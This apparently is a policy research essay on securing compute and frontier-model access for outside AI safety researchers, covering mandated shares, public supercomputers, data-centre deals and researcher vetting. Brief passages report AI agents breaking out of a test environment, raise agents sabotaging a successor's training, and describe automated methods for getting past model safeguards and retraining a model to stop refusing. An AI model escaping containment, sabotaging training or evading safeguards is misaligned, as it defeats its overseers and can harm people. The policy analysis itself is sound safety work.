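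These rules would remove the two causes of the access gap that Nardo ranks as most severe, non-release and release lag, but would do less about the others. A company could still release a model at a very high price or with low usage limits. Patel also suggests that it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals can't use them during the wait. Outside safety researchers would then have the newest model but couldn't use it for much of their work, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. Patel's rule wouldn't help them much unless approved safety researchers were exempt from these refusals.

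Nardo thinks Kokotajlo's mandate would probably be better than the present situation but much harder to achieve than access for selected outsiders. A very broad coalition might support it, but if safety groups joined a public campaign, companies might start to see them as opponents. A company might also refuse to help a few safety groups because it feared everyone else would demand the same.

### A share during the waiting period

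Amodei's proposal would work somewhat like a guaranteed share, because a company's safety staff could use a new model 60 to 90 days before its capability researchers could. Outside safety groups would still have the old model during that time, so the rule could widen the gap between safety researchers inside and outside the company.

Legislators could extend the exemption to approved outside groups. The company would give up relatively little at this stage, since the model already exists and the company can't yet use it to build a successor. It would still give up some computing capacity, because it could use the same chips for older models, as OpenAI did in August when it restricted Astra. For Anthropic, a 1% share over 90 days would be about 130,000 active agent-hours.

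A company could also get around the requirement by labelling a lot of capability research as safety research. Publishing the results, as the AI Futures Project recommends for its compute minimum, would reduce the temptation to do this.

The other principles in Amodei's essay would create some of the rules and institutions that a guaranteed share needs. They would cover only frontier companies and exempt small developers. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. If Congress also rejected broad preemption, a state could add a duty to provide capacity.

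Some politicians think limits like these are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, outside groups could claim a share only of the models that remained legal, though companies would presumably have less reason to withhold those.

### Moving compute out of risky research

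Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the Institute for Progress plan in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). The plan responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research. Fist and colleagues think the word "pace" is too vague to guide policy, so they turn it into the conditional rule mentioned earlier, under which a company that crosses a risk threshold gets incentives to move resources to customers or to safety work.

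The work for customers would include building new applications, and the safety work could either improve the models or help society withstand misuse. Fist and colleagues stress that under this plan AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

The plan would change how companies use their compute but would not require them to give any of it away. A company that crossed a threshold could move all the freed compute to its paying customers and its own safety team, so outside groups would be guaranteed a share only if the government had reserved part of it for them beforehand.

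Fist and colleagues also list five criteria for policies that governments should adopt now. These policies should target serious and irreversible harms, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should be useful even if the risks turn out to be small, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

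A small guaranteed share does fairly well on the first four criteria. Safety research on today's models is useful whether or not research automation becomes dangerous. A duty that applied to every frontier developer wouldn't penalise the careful ones, and a 1% share of agents would take almost nothing from customers. The fifth criterion is harder to meet, because whoever approves the researchers could favour friendly ones.

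Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, including more money for CAISI, CAISI guidelines on managing rapid improvements in AI, and a consortium to develop technology for verifying what AI hardware is doing. Verification could eventually help to enforce a share, because a regulator that could confirm how many chips a company used for its own research agents would depend less on the company's records.

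Chan, Winter and colleagues make milder recommendations, but the paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Chan and colleagues name safety research as a possible priority for governments that want to steer AI development. If existing incentives fall short, they suggest that policymakers support it through tax incentives, allocations of compute, prizes and advance commitments to buy the results. They don't propose a percentage or say that the compute should come from developers.

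Two of the paper's other suggestions are relevant to outside access. It suggests that policymakers consider requiring independent third parties to evaluate AI systems before internal use, or placing such parties inside certain companies. It also calls for citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI systems that can help them detect, document and contest harmful or unlawful uses of AI. This second suggestion is closer to a guaranteed share than most of the paper because it is about using models, but it is meant for watchdogs and doesn't mention the developers' best internal models.

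### Misuse, security and trade secrets

The main objection to forcing companies to release their models publicly is that someone might use them to do harm. Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its own successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, Patel doesn't trust them to catch agents sabotaging the next model's training. Patel therefore sees the safety problems of public release as a subset of those a company has to solve anyway.

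Patel's argument is good evidence against careless internal use, but it doesn't show that public access is safe. Inside a company, most users are trustworthy and the main worry is the model itself. Public release exposes the model to people who want to cause harm and will keep trying until a safeguard fails. A well-behaved model could therefore be safe for a company's research and still help a determined criminal.

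Misuse is a weaker objection when access is limited to a small number of approved researchers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusals to carry out a cyberattack, but they think companies can reduce this risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, minimal permissions and records of what each user did. The agents themselves are also a risk. OpenAI's own agents broke out of their test environment in July, and a ten-person nonprofit would be less able to contain such agents. Outside groups' agents would be safer running on the developer's systems, under the same monitoring as the agents its staff use.

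That would also suit the proposal by Chan and colleagues that policymakers consider requiring some automated research systems to run in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. But researchers could not work remotely on an isolated network and would have to travel to the company, so the law could require the developer to provide desk space as well as agent-hours.

Letting outsiders study a model puts trade secrets at much greater risk than letting them use it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely a model rates each possible next word. Researchers have used them to work out parts of a model's hidden design. An outside group that wants an agent to write code doesn't need log-probabilities, so a clause that covers only use could let the company withhold them. Studying a model's internals would need separate terms.

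Technical protection for deeper access isn't ready for long projects. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that let one party work with another's data without seeing it, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. That would be awkward for an agent that works through the night or for six days.

Evaluators who review several companies could also unintentionally pass on what they learn, Charnock and colleagues warn. The law would have to let developers protect real secrets without letting them suppress criticism. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason for redaction. A statute could adopt the same rule and let the regulator settle disputes.

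### Cost

The computing for 1% of a developer's agents would cost very little. Staff time could be a bigger burden, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for abuse. Charnock and colleagues note that the people who know how to do this may have no time to spare. They suggest that companies follow common standards and appoint one person to deal with outside evaluators. A law could save some of this time by replacing separate negotiations with a single set of terms.

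The example clause covers only agents, but a group that retrains small models needs many more chips for its experiments than for its agents, as calculated earlier. Adding experiment compute to paragraph 3 would make the share more useful to researchers, but it would also raise costs and give companies a better reason to fight the share in court.

### A state that restricts access

A government with the power to require access can also prevent it. In June, the US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, and the company went on developing stronger models. thezvi argues that stopping a company from serving a model does not slow development and probably speeds it up slightly by freeing resources. The directive also ended the US National Security Agency's access to Mythos, he reports, so a government can evidently cut off users it wants to help.

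Chan and colleagues also worry that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite. A government could similarly abuse the power to approve groups for a guaranteed share. It might remove a group that studied the government's use of AI, or one that called for a slowdown when officials wanted speed. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving the approval power to a body separate from the one that controls exports, requiring it to publish its reasons for rejecting a group, and letting the group appeal to a court.

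The clause could also bar a developer from using a model for its own capability research while a government order prevented it from providing that model to approved researchers. Companies would then have a strong reason to argue against careless restrictions, and officials who cut off outside researchers would have to accept slower progress at home. But a government that thought it was in a race with China would probably refuse to pass such a rule, or would suspend it at the first emergency.

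## Computing capacity held by governments, institutes and funders

Outside safety groups could also use computers that belong to governments, safety institutes or charitable funders. A developer that runs short of chips can't take back time on a public supercomputer, and a group can work there on questions that developers would rather avoid.

Public computing would give independent researchers compute but not the best models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) on its own systems, and nobody can run the model without them. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute is often difficult for independent researchers. To get models as well as compute, these researchers could run open-weight models, persuade a developer to put a closed model in a secure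 government facility, or have a government buy them time on closed models.

### Running open-weight models

Anyone with powerful enough chips can download an open-weight model and run it. The developer can't withdraw the copy, add classifiers to it or read the user's logs. Researchers can also retrain the model and examine its internals, and Thinking Machines Lab gives credits for this kind of work.

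The disadvantage is that open models are weaker. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

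A developer's staff can use each model before its release, so they are further ahead than these figures suggest. The rough conversion from METR's data implied that the public is about two months behind Anthropic's staff. If so, a group using open models is six to nine months behind those staff. On the AI Futures curve, a lag that long would be severe by 2029 for work that agents can do almost entirely by themselves, and much milder where people still do half the work.

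Nardo considers weaker models a bad fallback unless outside work is so nearly finished that extra speed would add little. Outsiders could focus on conceptual questions, where AI helps less, and leave experiments to safety staff inside the companies. But Nardo expects AI to speed up conceptual work substantially within 18 months too.

Open models may already be good enough for some projects. Claude Opus 4.6, which ran Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, came out in February 2026. In November, an open model seven months behind would match the closed models of April. An outside group could therefore probably repeat that study with open-weight agents, provided the lag on research tasks is similar to the lag on cybersecurity.

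Either of the Chinese companies that built GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could also stop publishing weights, and some government laboratories may refuse to run Chinese models. A group that runs agents on its own machines also has to contain them itself, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

### What an open-weight agent costs

Running an open model is cheaper than buying Claude agents only if each server can support enough agents at once. For a server with n chips, the break-even number is

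agents = (n × price per chip-hour) / price per agent-hour

Public spending gives a rough estimate of what a chip-hour costs. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the state will have invested about £350 million by 2030 in two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, which together have 6,472 chips. If those chips run 80% of the time for five years, each chip-hour costs about £1.54, or roughly $2. This estimate is probably a little high for the existing chips, because the total may include later upgrades. A commercial cloud company would add its profit, so the examples here use $4 as a cautious upper estimate.

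Agents cost about $4 an hour in Anthropic's August study. At $2 a chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour and breaks even if it runs four agents at once. At $4 a chip-hour, it has to run eight agents. If the open model takes twice as long as Claude to finish a task, the server has to run twice as many agents to break even, or eight and 16. This looks achievable because a server can process many agents' requests together, but the group also has to pay engineers to keep the server running.

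Companies already use Isambard-AI to serve models as well as train them. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the company Doubleword runs models there at 90–95% lower cost than other leading providers. The university operates the machine and has a reason to advertise it, so the saving needs an independent check.

### Hosting a closed model in a government facility

A developer could instead put a copy of a closed model in a secure government-run facility. The developer would encrypt the weights, and only approved machines inside could decrypt them. Researchers would bring their tasks to the facility, run agents on the government's chips, and take out results after staff had checked them for anything that could reveal the weights.

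Under this arrangement, the developer wouldn't see the researchers' questions or slow down their agents when its own chips were busy. That would suit groups wary of working on a company laptop. The government could also let researchers fine-tune the model and run experiments on it.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This precedent suggests that a developer will let weights leave its own data centres for an important enough customer. No government appears to host a closed model for outside safety researchers.

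The nearest proposal is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Fist and colleagues recommend that the Department of War, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test those guidelines in a government facility. A facility for researchers would need the same protections but would be harder to secure because outsiders would enter it every day.

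Developers would have good reasons to refuse to give an outside facility their model weights. Each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and a company may not want its government to hold its best model. The facility would also need suitable chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and adapting a model to a different kind of chip can take engineers a long time.

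Slow delivery could make hosting nearly useless. If a facility took three months to install each model, its researchers would always be using an old one. A hosting agreement should therefore measure the delivery deadline from the model's first use inside the company, as the example clause does. The government would also control access, so it could exclude its critics or keep the machines for its own work.

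### Buying access with public money

Buying time on closed models is much simpler, because a government wouldn't have to build anything and could start as soon as officials signed a contract. It could match a 1% share of Anthropic's research agents for the $10.5 million a year calculated earlier.

A government, like a philanthropist, can buy only the capacity a developer is willing to sell. Public money would also pay the developer's markup, which some voters would reasonably see as a subsidy to a rich industry.

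Governments have more bargaining power than nonprofits. A defence ministry, for example, could make access for safety researchers a condition of a much larger purchase. This would work best with a developer that wanted the ministry's business and had no strong reason to keep the model internal.

Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISI sign contracts directly with frontier developers to support priority research, for example by subsidizing compute for alignment teams. The subsidies would apparently go to teams inside the companies. CAISI could use the same kind of contract to buy agent-hours for outside groups.

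### Public supercomputers

The UK publishes the clearest figures on its public computing capacity. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Neither machine had grown between the resource's opening in July 2025 and April 2026, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

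The UK government's compute roadmap allots more than £1 billion to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030 and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. techUK's *UK AI innovation boost as government invests £36m* (2026) describes an early step, an upgrade with AMD chips that would make Dawn six times as powerful. Deployment was due to begin in spring, but the minister's April answer still listed only the old chips. In August AMD joined the list of partners in the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026), which suggests progress but doesn't show that the new chips are running.

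An AIRR allocation is small compared with a developer's compute but useful for safety experiments. The largest allocation so far was 150,000 chip-hours over six months, equal to about 34 chips running continuously, and applications for it closed in January. First-time users can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months. In Anthropic's August study, agents tried 1,601 training methods, each taking about half an hour on one chip, for a total of roughly 800 chip-hours. A first-time user's allocation would be enough to repeat that training 12 times, not counting the compute for running the agents or scoring each method.

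AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, so most American safety groups can't use the machines. None of the access routes reserves time for safety research. If the government set aside 1% of Isambard-AI, safety researchers would get about 477,000 chip-hours a year, equal to three of the largest allocations. The government could probably do this without a new law, because it already decides how to divide the machine's time among programmes. After the planned expansion, 1% of AIRR would equal about a fifth of its current capacity.

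The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has less computing of its own and depends heavily on contributions from agencies and companies. It began in the 2024 budget year as a pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) said was meant to show the value of shared computing, data, software and pre-trained models. At the start, OpenAI pledged a small contribution of up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. In 2024 the White House asked Congress for $30 million to fund a second year, FedScoop reported. NSF has since sought an operator for a permanent version, but its size is uncertain.

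Published plans from California and Europe show no comparable computing capacity set aside for safety. California's SB 53, which also requires safety disclosures, calls for a consortium to design a public cluster named CalCompute. The consortium's plan is due by January 2027, and the work depends on money from the legislature. Europe already has large machines such as JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which has about 24,000 of the same type of Nvidia chip as Isambard-AI. The EU is building "AI factories" around such machines, mainly to help start-ups, industry and scientists.

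| Resource | Size | Status | Amount for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AIRR | 6,472 chips in April 2026 | Running, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | None reserved |
| US NAIRR | Mostly contributed computing and credits | Pilot since 2024, permanent form uncertain | Up to $1 million in OpenAI credits at the start |
| CalCompute | No machine yet | Plan due by January 2027 | None reserved |
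| JUPITER | About 24,000 chips | Running since 2025 | None known |

### Safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has better access to models than any university. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and "priority access to top models". It also uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026).

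This access seems to be mainly for studying the models. Nardo points out that METR and the institute are already secure enough to handle unreleased models, but as far as Nardo knew, neither could use the companies' best internal models to speed up its own research. The institute's access doesn't extend to the researchers it funds.

The UK's AI Security Institute funds outside safety researchers mainly through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund reached its present £27 million in February 2026, with about a fifth coming from OpenAI. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, so the average was about £450,000. The smallest grants are £50,000.

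Along with grants, the project offers recipients cloud computing, credits for using models, and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The original UK AI Security Institute call for applications named Amazon Web Services as the source of the computing. This combination suits groups that want to use agents, which need chips for experiments, credits to run the agents and salaries for people to check the work. The credits don't cover unreleased models. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but the institute no longer expects to run it this year, so hiring people for a long project on the expectation of another grant would be risky.

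CAISI has a much smaller budget. It is $10 million for 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post by Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. That is a weak source, but it indicates the rough scale. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, has recommended $50–100 million. Fist and colleagues regard these amounts as a minimum, since preparing for fully automated AI research would probably take much more.

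An $84 million budget would provide about $457,000 per employee for salaries, offices and computing. If each employee cost $250,000 before computing, the remaining $38 million would run about 1,100 chips all year at $4 per chip-hour, or 2,200 at $2. That would be enough for serious testing, but the proposal reserves none of it for outside groups.

The same plan includes shared test sites for AI hardware, where government, industry and nonprofits could develop ways to verify what chips are doing. These sites would directly benefit groups that study how to verify a slowdown, but probably not researchers who study deception or train monitors.

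### Donated and philanthropic computing

Nvidia's commitment to UK researchers is the closest thing to a fixed reservation of compute for outside safety research. In October, the company promised them $50 million of computing a year for five years, through British cloud companies, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Some of it will support the Oxford-led BOLD laboratory, the SOFAIR laboratory led by University College London, and Imperial College London, but most will go to the wider UK safety and security research community.

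One year of Nvidia's donation is worth more than the first round of the Alignment Project, which was about $36 million. At $2 to $4 a chip-hour, it would keep between 1,400 and 2,900 chips running all year, though the real number depends on the price Nvidia uses to value its gift. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developer, so researchers there will mostly have to use the donated chips with open-weight models or paid foreign models. Nvidia also sells chips to the developers whose agents these researchers will study, and this could affect which projects it is willing to support.

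Philanthropists have provided shared chips for safety research on a smaller scale. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has run a free cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips with a team to support its users. Isambard-AI has 21 times as many chips, and they are newer. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they had safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, another funder. It may have since changed these terms or closed the cluster.

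CAIS lists results that show how much outsiders can do with modest computing. In one project, researchers found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of open-weight models, then found that it also worked on closed ones such as GPT-4. In another, researchers spent a few hundred dollars to retrain Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused less than 1% of harmful instructions.

Recent grants are much larger. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a new alignment organisation, formerly called Sequent, that wants to work on more equal terms with frontier developers. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on the organisation's hiring and compute needs. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the money to other researchers. The whole grant is about 0.7% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year.

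According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, this is its largest AI safety grant. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, also encourages the groups it supports to ask for bigger compute budgets. Bigger budgets are probably the easiest way to get outside groups more compute for experiments, because a funder can just add money to a grant.

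Funders are less independent of AI companies than they look. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, whose chief scientist investigated OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two major donors, also have much of their wealth in AI.

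Chen asks how likely frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's guess of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Another suggested that safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled, so the loss might not matter much. But a group that still had work to do would be better off with chips it already owned than with a grant its funder could no longer pay.

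### Trading a data centre for access

Nardo proposes that philanthropists buy a data centre and rent it to a developer on condition that the developer lets outside safety groups use its best internal models. Developers need chips to run their own agents and experiments, train new models, and serve customers who will pay very high prices, and governments may require them to serve the military first. If these competing uses grow faster than the supply of chips, the data centre's owner will have more bargaining power.

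The owner can enforce this arrangement without going to court, which is an advantage over a promise or an ordinary contract. If the developer cuts off the safety groups, the owner can stop renting out the chips. Nardo suggests that the philanthropists might need to physically own the chips and hire their own guards, because a cloud company might break its contract with them.

Nardo's example is a $1 billion data centre. The UK's £350 million for 6,472 chips comes to about £54,000, or $72,000, per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 13,800 chips with the buildings to hold them, though newer chips could cost more. The rest of the calculation assumes a rent of $3 per chip-hour, halfway between the earlier figures:

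| Item | Amount per year | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for 13,800 chips | $363 million | 1.6% of Anthropic's $22 billion spending on compute |
| A 1% share of Anthropic's research agents | $10.5 million | 2.9% of the rent |

The owner could pay for the agents in full by cutting the rent by about 3%, so their cost shouldn't prevent a deal. The developer would mainly have to decide whether 1.6% more compute justified the security risk of letting outsiders use an unreleased model. A company that could rent chips elsewhere would probably say no, but one that couldn't might agree.

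The data centre's bargaining value would fall quickly. If the developer's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a data centre with 1.6% as much compute as the developer would have only 0.4% as much after a year. The owner would have to make a deal early or keep adding chips. Buying an existing data centre would be faster than building one, which can take more than a year.

Renting chips to a developer could also speed up the capability research that safety groups worry about. In Gan's model, a developer that used all the extra chips for this research would progress about 1.6% faster, bringing the end of an 18-month period forward by at most nine days. The effect would be smaller if the developer would otherwise have rented chips from someone else. The owner could require the developer to use the rented chips only to serve customers, but the developer could then move its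 other chips from serving customers to research.

A government order could also stop the developer from giving outsiders its models, as happened in June. The philanthropists could then use the chips for their own experiments, run open-weight models on them or rent them out. They would recover more of their money than if they had bought credits, but they would have to manage a large technical operation that has little to do with safety research.

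### Comparing the routes

| Route | How soon it could start | Independence from developers | Best model available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on public or rented chips | Weeks | High | About six to nine months behind developers' staff | $2–4 per chip-hour, or free with a public allocation |
| Closed model in a government facility | Probably years | High day to day, but the developer must deliver each model | Possibly the newest internal model | Secure building, chips and staff |
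| Access bought with public money | Months | Low, since the developer runs the service | Best model on sale, or better if the contract provides it | About $4 per agent-hour |
| Data centre rented out in exchange for access | A year or more | Moderate, since the owner can withdraw the chips | Whatever the two sides agree | About $1 billion at the start, partly recovered in rent |

No route to the newest internal models is both quick and certain. Hosting would be best for independent work on those models, but a developer would have to agree to it or a law would have to require it. A developer might grant access sooner in exchange for use of the data centre, but only if it needed the chips badly enough.

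Outside groups can already combine purchased agents with public chips for research that doesn't need an unreleased model. In Anthropic's August study, the agents working on one failure cost at most about $960 in model use, so repairing all ten failures would cost less than $10,000, not counting the agents that surveyed the literature. A British university with $10,000 and a first-time AIRR allocation could run a similar study this winter, though it would still need researchers to build the tests and read the results.

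## Choosing who gets the capacity

Anyone can rent chips and run an open-weight model without a developer's permission. But if a developer or government reserves agent-hours on the best models, somebody has to choose who gets them, and demand could be high. Anthropic's programme offering $1,000 credits sometimes draws thousands of applications in a week.

### Who may apply

The simplest entry rule is a list of named organisations. *Model access for third-parties* lists a deliberately broad set of outsiders, from METR to academic labs, theorists, toolmakers and people working on brain uploads. Nardo doesn't rank them, and acknowledges that three to five might account for most of the value. A developer could vet five organisations fairly quickly, but a fixed list would shut out groups that don't exist yet and give whoever wrote it a lot of power over a young field.

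A rule based on type of institution would be more open. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but only those who belong to a research organisation can request non-public data. EU law defines this as a university, research institute or similar body that works on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests its profits in research or has a recognised public-interest mission. The same rule would admit university labs and probably METR. It would probably exclude Goodfire, which is a commercial company, and anyone who works alone. A programme could let an established group sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for how she uses her account.

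Eligibility could also depend on the project, but this is difficult because safety research can improve capabilities too. Better weak-to-strong training, for example, would help any developer whose data is badly labelled. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists what counts as research as one of the difficult questions that graded access would raise.

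Reviewers could ask applicants what a developer would do with a successful result. If the developer would only use it to build a stronger model, the project doesn't belong in the programme. If the result would help with both safety and capabilities, reviewers could accept the project and have the applicants show their findings to a safety institute before publishing them.

When the share is small, mistakes in this sorting would add little labour to capabilities work. If a fifth of the work done with a 1% share helped capabilities, that would equal only 0.2% of the developer's own agent labour. This estimate leaves out ideas, though, and one good idea about training could be worth far more than the hours it took to find. Reviewers should therefore read proposals about training methods more closely than those for audits and forecasts.

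### Vetting applicants

An identity check establishes who holds an account and which organisation vouches for them, but not whether their laptop is secure, so a programme also needs security checks.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each kind of access could help someone steal, alter or misuse a closed model. The report, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. The table gives some of its ratings.

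| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Tampering with the model | Access that outlasts its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Medium | High | Not rated | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Connect the model to tools | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |

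A group that only wants agent-hours still needs to send requests and connect the model to tools, so it isn't necessarily low-risk. Hurel and colleagues worry that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a tool that an agent uses. These ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements, some of the threats are hypothetical, and Google supported the project. The ratings also cover evaluators, who test models, not groups that run agents for months on their own research.

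The recommended controls begin with screening the staff and assessing the organisation's security. During the work, recipients sign in with hardware keys, can access only what their task requires, and accept that the developer logs their sessions. Their credentials then expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control, while developers and recipients share responsibility for nearly all the procedural and contractual ones. A ten-person nonprofit could struggle with its part. A funder could pay for one security assessment per group, and developers could agree to accept the result, so that groups don't have to repeat it for every company.

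Vetting researchers is not enough protection if they receive something they can copy. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A programme that supplies agent-hours avoids this particular kind of leak because the weights stay on the developer's machines.

Nationality matters because of export controls. A programme that recorded citizenship when it approved people could respond to an order like the one in June by suspending access only for the people it covered. Making citizenship a condition of entry would do much more harm, because an American programme open only to citizens would shut out most researchers in Britain, where much of the field works.

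Conflicts of interest are harder to handle. Under the DSA, researchers declare that they are independent of commercial interests and disclose the source, amount and duration of the project's funding. A strict version of that test would exclude a large part of the AI safety field, because some researchers used to work for developers or hold shares in them, and major donors have much of their wealth in AI. Disclosure should be enough for most recipients. A shareholder does little harm by using agents to improve a monitor, but shareholders should not evaluate the company or help choose the recipients.

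### Graded access

In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed graded access, in which researchers would get only the access their project needed and the most sensitive features would go to those who had earned more trust. After twelve interviews and a review of published papers, they recommended that developers build a research API, a version of the customer interface with extra features for researchers. It would offer more information about each model, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and continued access to old versions.

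The interviewees mostly studied models, so the proposal doesn't address agents' running time. Its request for stable versions is still relevant, though, because a six-week agent experiment will be hard to interpret if the developer replaces the model in the fourth week.

A more recent scale for researchers who study models has three levels, which Charnock and colleagues matched to the EU's Code of Practice. The table shows what each level includes, with an example project.

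| Level | What the researcher can do | What the developer discloses | Example project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, read its raw reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch filters off | System prompt, list of safeguards, sensitive topics in the training data | Measure how often the model attempts sabotage |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune on custom data and see word probabilities | Also detailed descriptions of internal tests | Try to train away a bad habit |
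| AL3, white-box | Also examine and change the model's internal signals | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Search for hidden goals |

A group that only wants agents to write code doesn't need even AL1, which includes versions of the model without safety training. A programme should therefore decide separately how many hours a group gets and how deeply it can examine the model. A forecasting group might get 20,000 agent-hours on the ordinary model, while a team that studies model internals might get a few hundred hours at AL3.

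### How the EU vets researchers

The DSA is a useful precedent because public authorities, rather than the platforms, vet researchers who want non-public data. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which supplements the Act.

1. Platforms publish catalogues of the data that researchers can request. Researchers may also ask for data that a catalogue doesn't mention.
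2. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. This is often Ireland, and in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator encourages EU researchers to start at home because it expects many applications.
3. The regulator checks the applicants' affiliation, commercial independence and funding. It also checks that the project needs the data and that the researchers can keep it secure.
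4. If the application passes, the regulator grants "vetted researcher" status. This covers only the specific project, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request that sets out how it must provide the data.
5. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, for example to protect trade secrets. The two sides can try mediation, and the regulator can consult independent experts.
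6. The platform gives the researchers access.

The system opened on 28 October 2025 and has drawn far fewer applications than expected. Mason Hayes & Curran, a law firm, reported that 103 of the 116 researchers who answered an Irish survey planned to apply within a year and expected to submit 602 applications in total. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49, according to the European Commission (2026). At the pace the survey implied, they would have received more than 300 by then.

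In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a team recounts applying for TikTok data on the opening day. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot that covered the procedure thoroughly. The Irish regulator still rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed on five of seven points. In a later client note, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson reported that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data from a platform. Perhaps other researchers were waiting to see whether anyone succeeded.

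Eighty working days would be far too long to wait for access to an AI model. A group that applied on the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview would have received an answer after the model's successor came out. A programme for agent-hours could instead approve each group for a year or two and let the approval carry over to new models. The programme's staff could then spend their time on the few projects that need deeper access.

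### Who decides

A developer could decide fastest, since it knows its own security needs and can open an account the same day. But it also has the strongest motive to choose badly. It could fill its quota with sympathetic researchers, or with groups too weak to find anything embarrassing, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. Anthropic, for example, doesn't explain rejections from its credit programme. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) suggest in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

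The DSA provides some evidence for this worry. It leaves platforms to vet researchers who want publicly accessible data, a route that should be quicker. But in its first year, platforms stalled requests and used inconsistent application forms, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*.

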